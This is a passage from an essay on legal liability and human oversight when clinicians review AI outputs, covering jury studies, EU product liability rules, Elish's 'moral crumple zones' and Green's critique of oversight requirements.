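Juries may already judge clinicians harshly for overriding an AI. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked 1,334 US adults to judge an imaginary lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or cancer. In the brain-bleed case, 73% sided with the patient when an AI had flagged the bleed, compared with 50% when the AI had missed it too and 56% when there was no AI. Participants were more lenient if they learned that half of the AI's flags were false.

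Every override leaves a record that a patient's lawyer can find. In the prescribing example, 85% of alerts are false, but a jury will hear about the correct alert that the doctor overrode. A doctor who fears this may follow alerts against their own judgement, which creates new errors. A hospital can protect its doctors better if it measures the positive predictive value of its alerts and records the reasons for overrides.

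Hospitals too can be liable for their employees' negligence, and sometimes for choosing or maintaining a tool badly. Claims against US developers are less predictable, partly because courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. The exemption for reviewable advice may help developers in court, since they can argue that the software was not meant to be the main basis for the decision.

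In the EU, a new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, that goes on sale after 9 December 2026. An injured patient will have to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the developer was negligent. Courts can presume the defect or the causal link if the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove. National law still governs claims against doctors, and the Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal on liability for AI.

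### Reviewers who absorb the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the person nearest to an automated system often takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. She compares a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, to the operator, who absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it.

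A pharmacist who must approve 400 AI-checked orders in an eight-hour shift without breaks has 72 seconds for each. If both the AI and the pharmacist miss a dangerous dose, the pharmacist's name is still on the order. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) argues that people often cannot provide the oversight that policies demand, and that the requirement can make a flawed system look safe enough to adopt. He would require institutions to show that their form of oversight works before they rely on it.

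A defender of human review can reply that clinicians catch many of AI's mistakes. Radiologists in the Swedish screening trial rejected most of the AI's false flags, and emergency doctors removed most of the unsupported statements from discharge documents. Clinicians can also examine the patient and notice things missing from the record. If they had no responsibility for the result, they would have less reason to look. The AI Act also requires hospitals to give overseers training, authority and support, so a reviewer who only signs wouldn't satisfy it.

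This reply is convincing for errors reviewers can see, but the same emergency doctors missed most of the wrongly expanded abbreviations. A hospital that knows its reviewers miss most errors of one kind can't reasonably treat their signature as the safeguard against those errors. It should change the software or the workload, and if it does neither, it deserves more of the blame than the reviewer.
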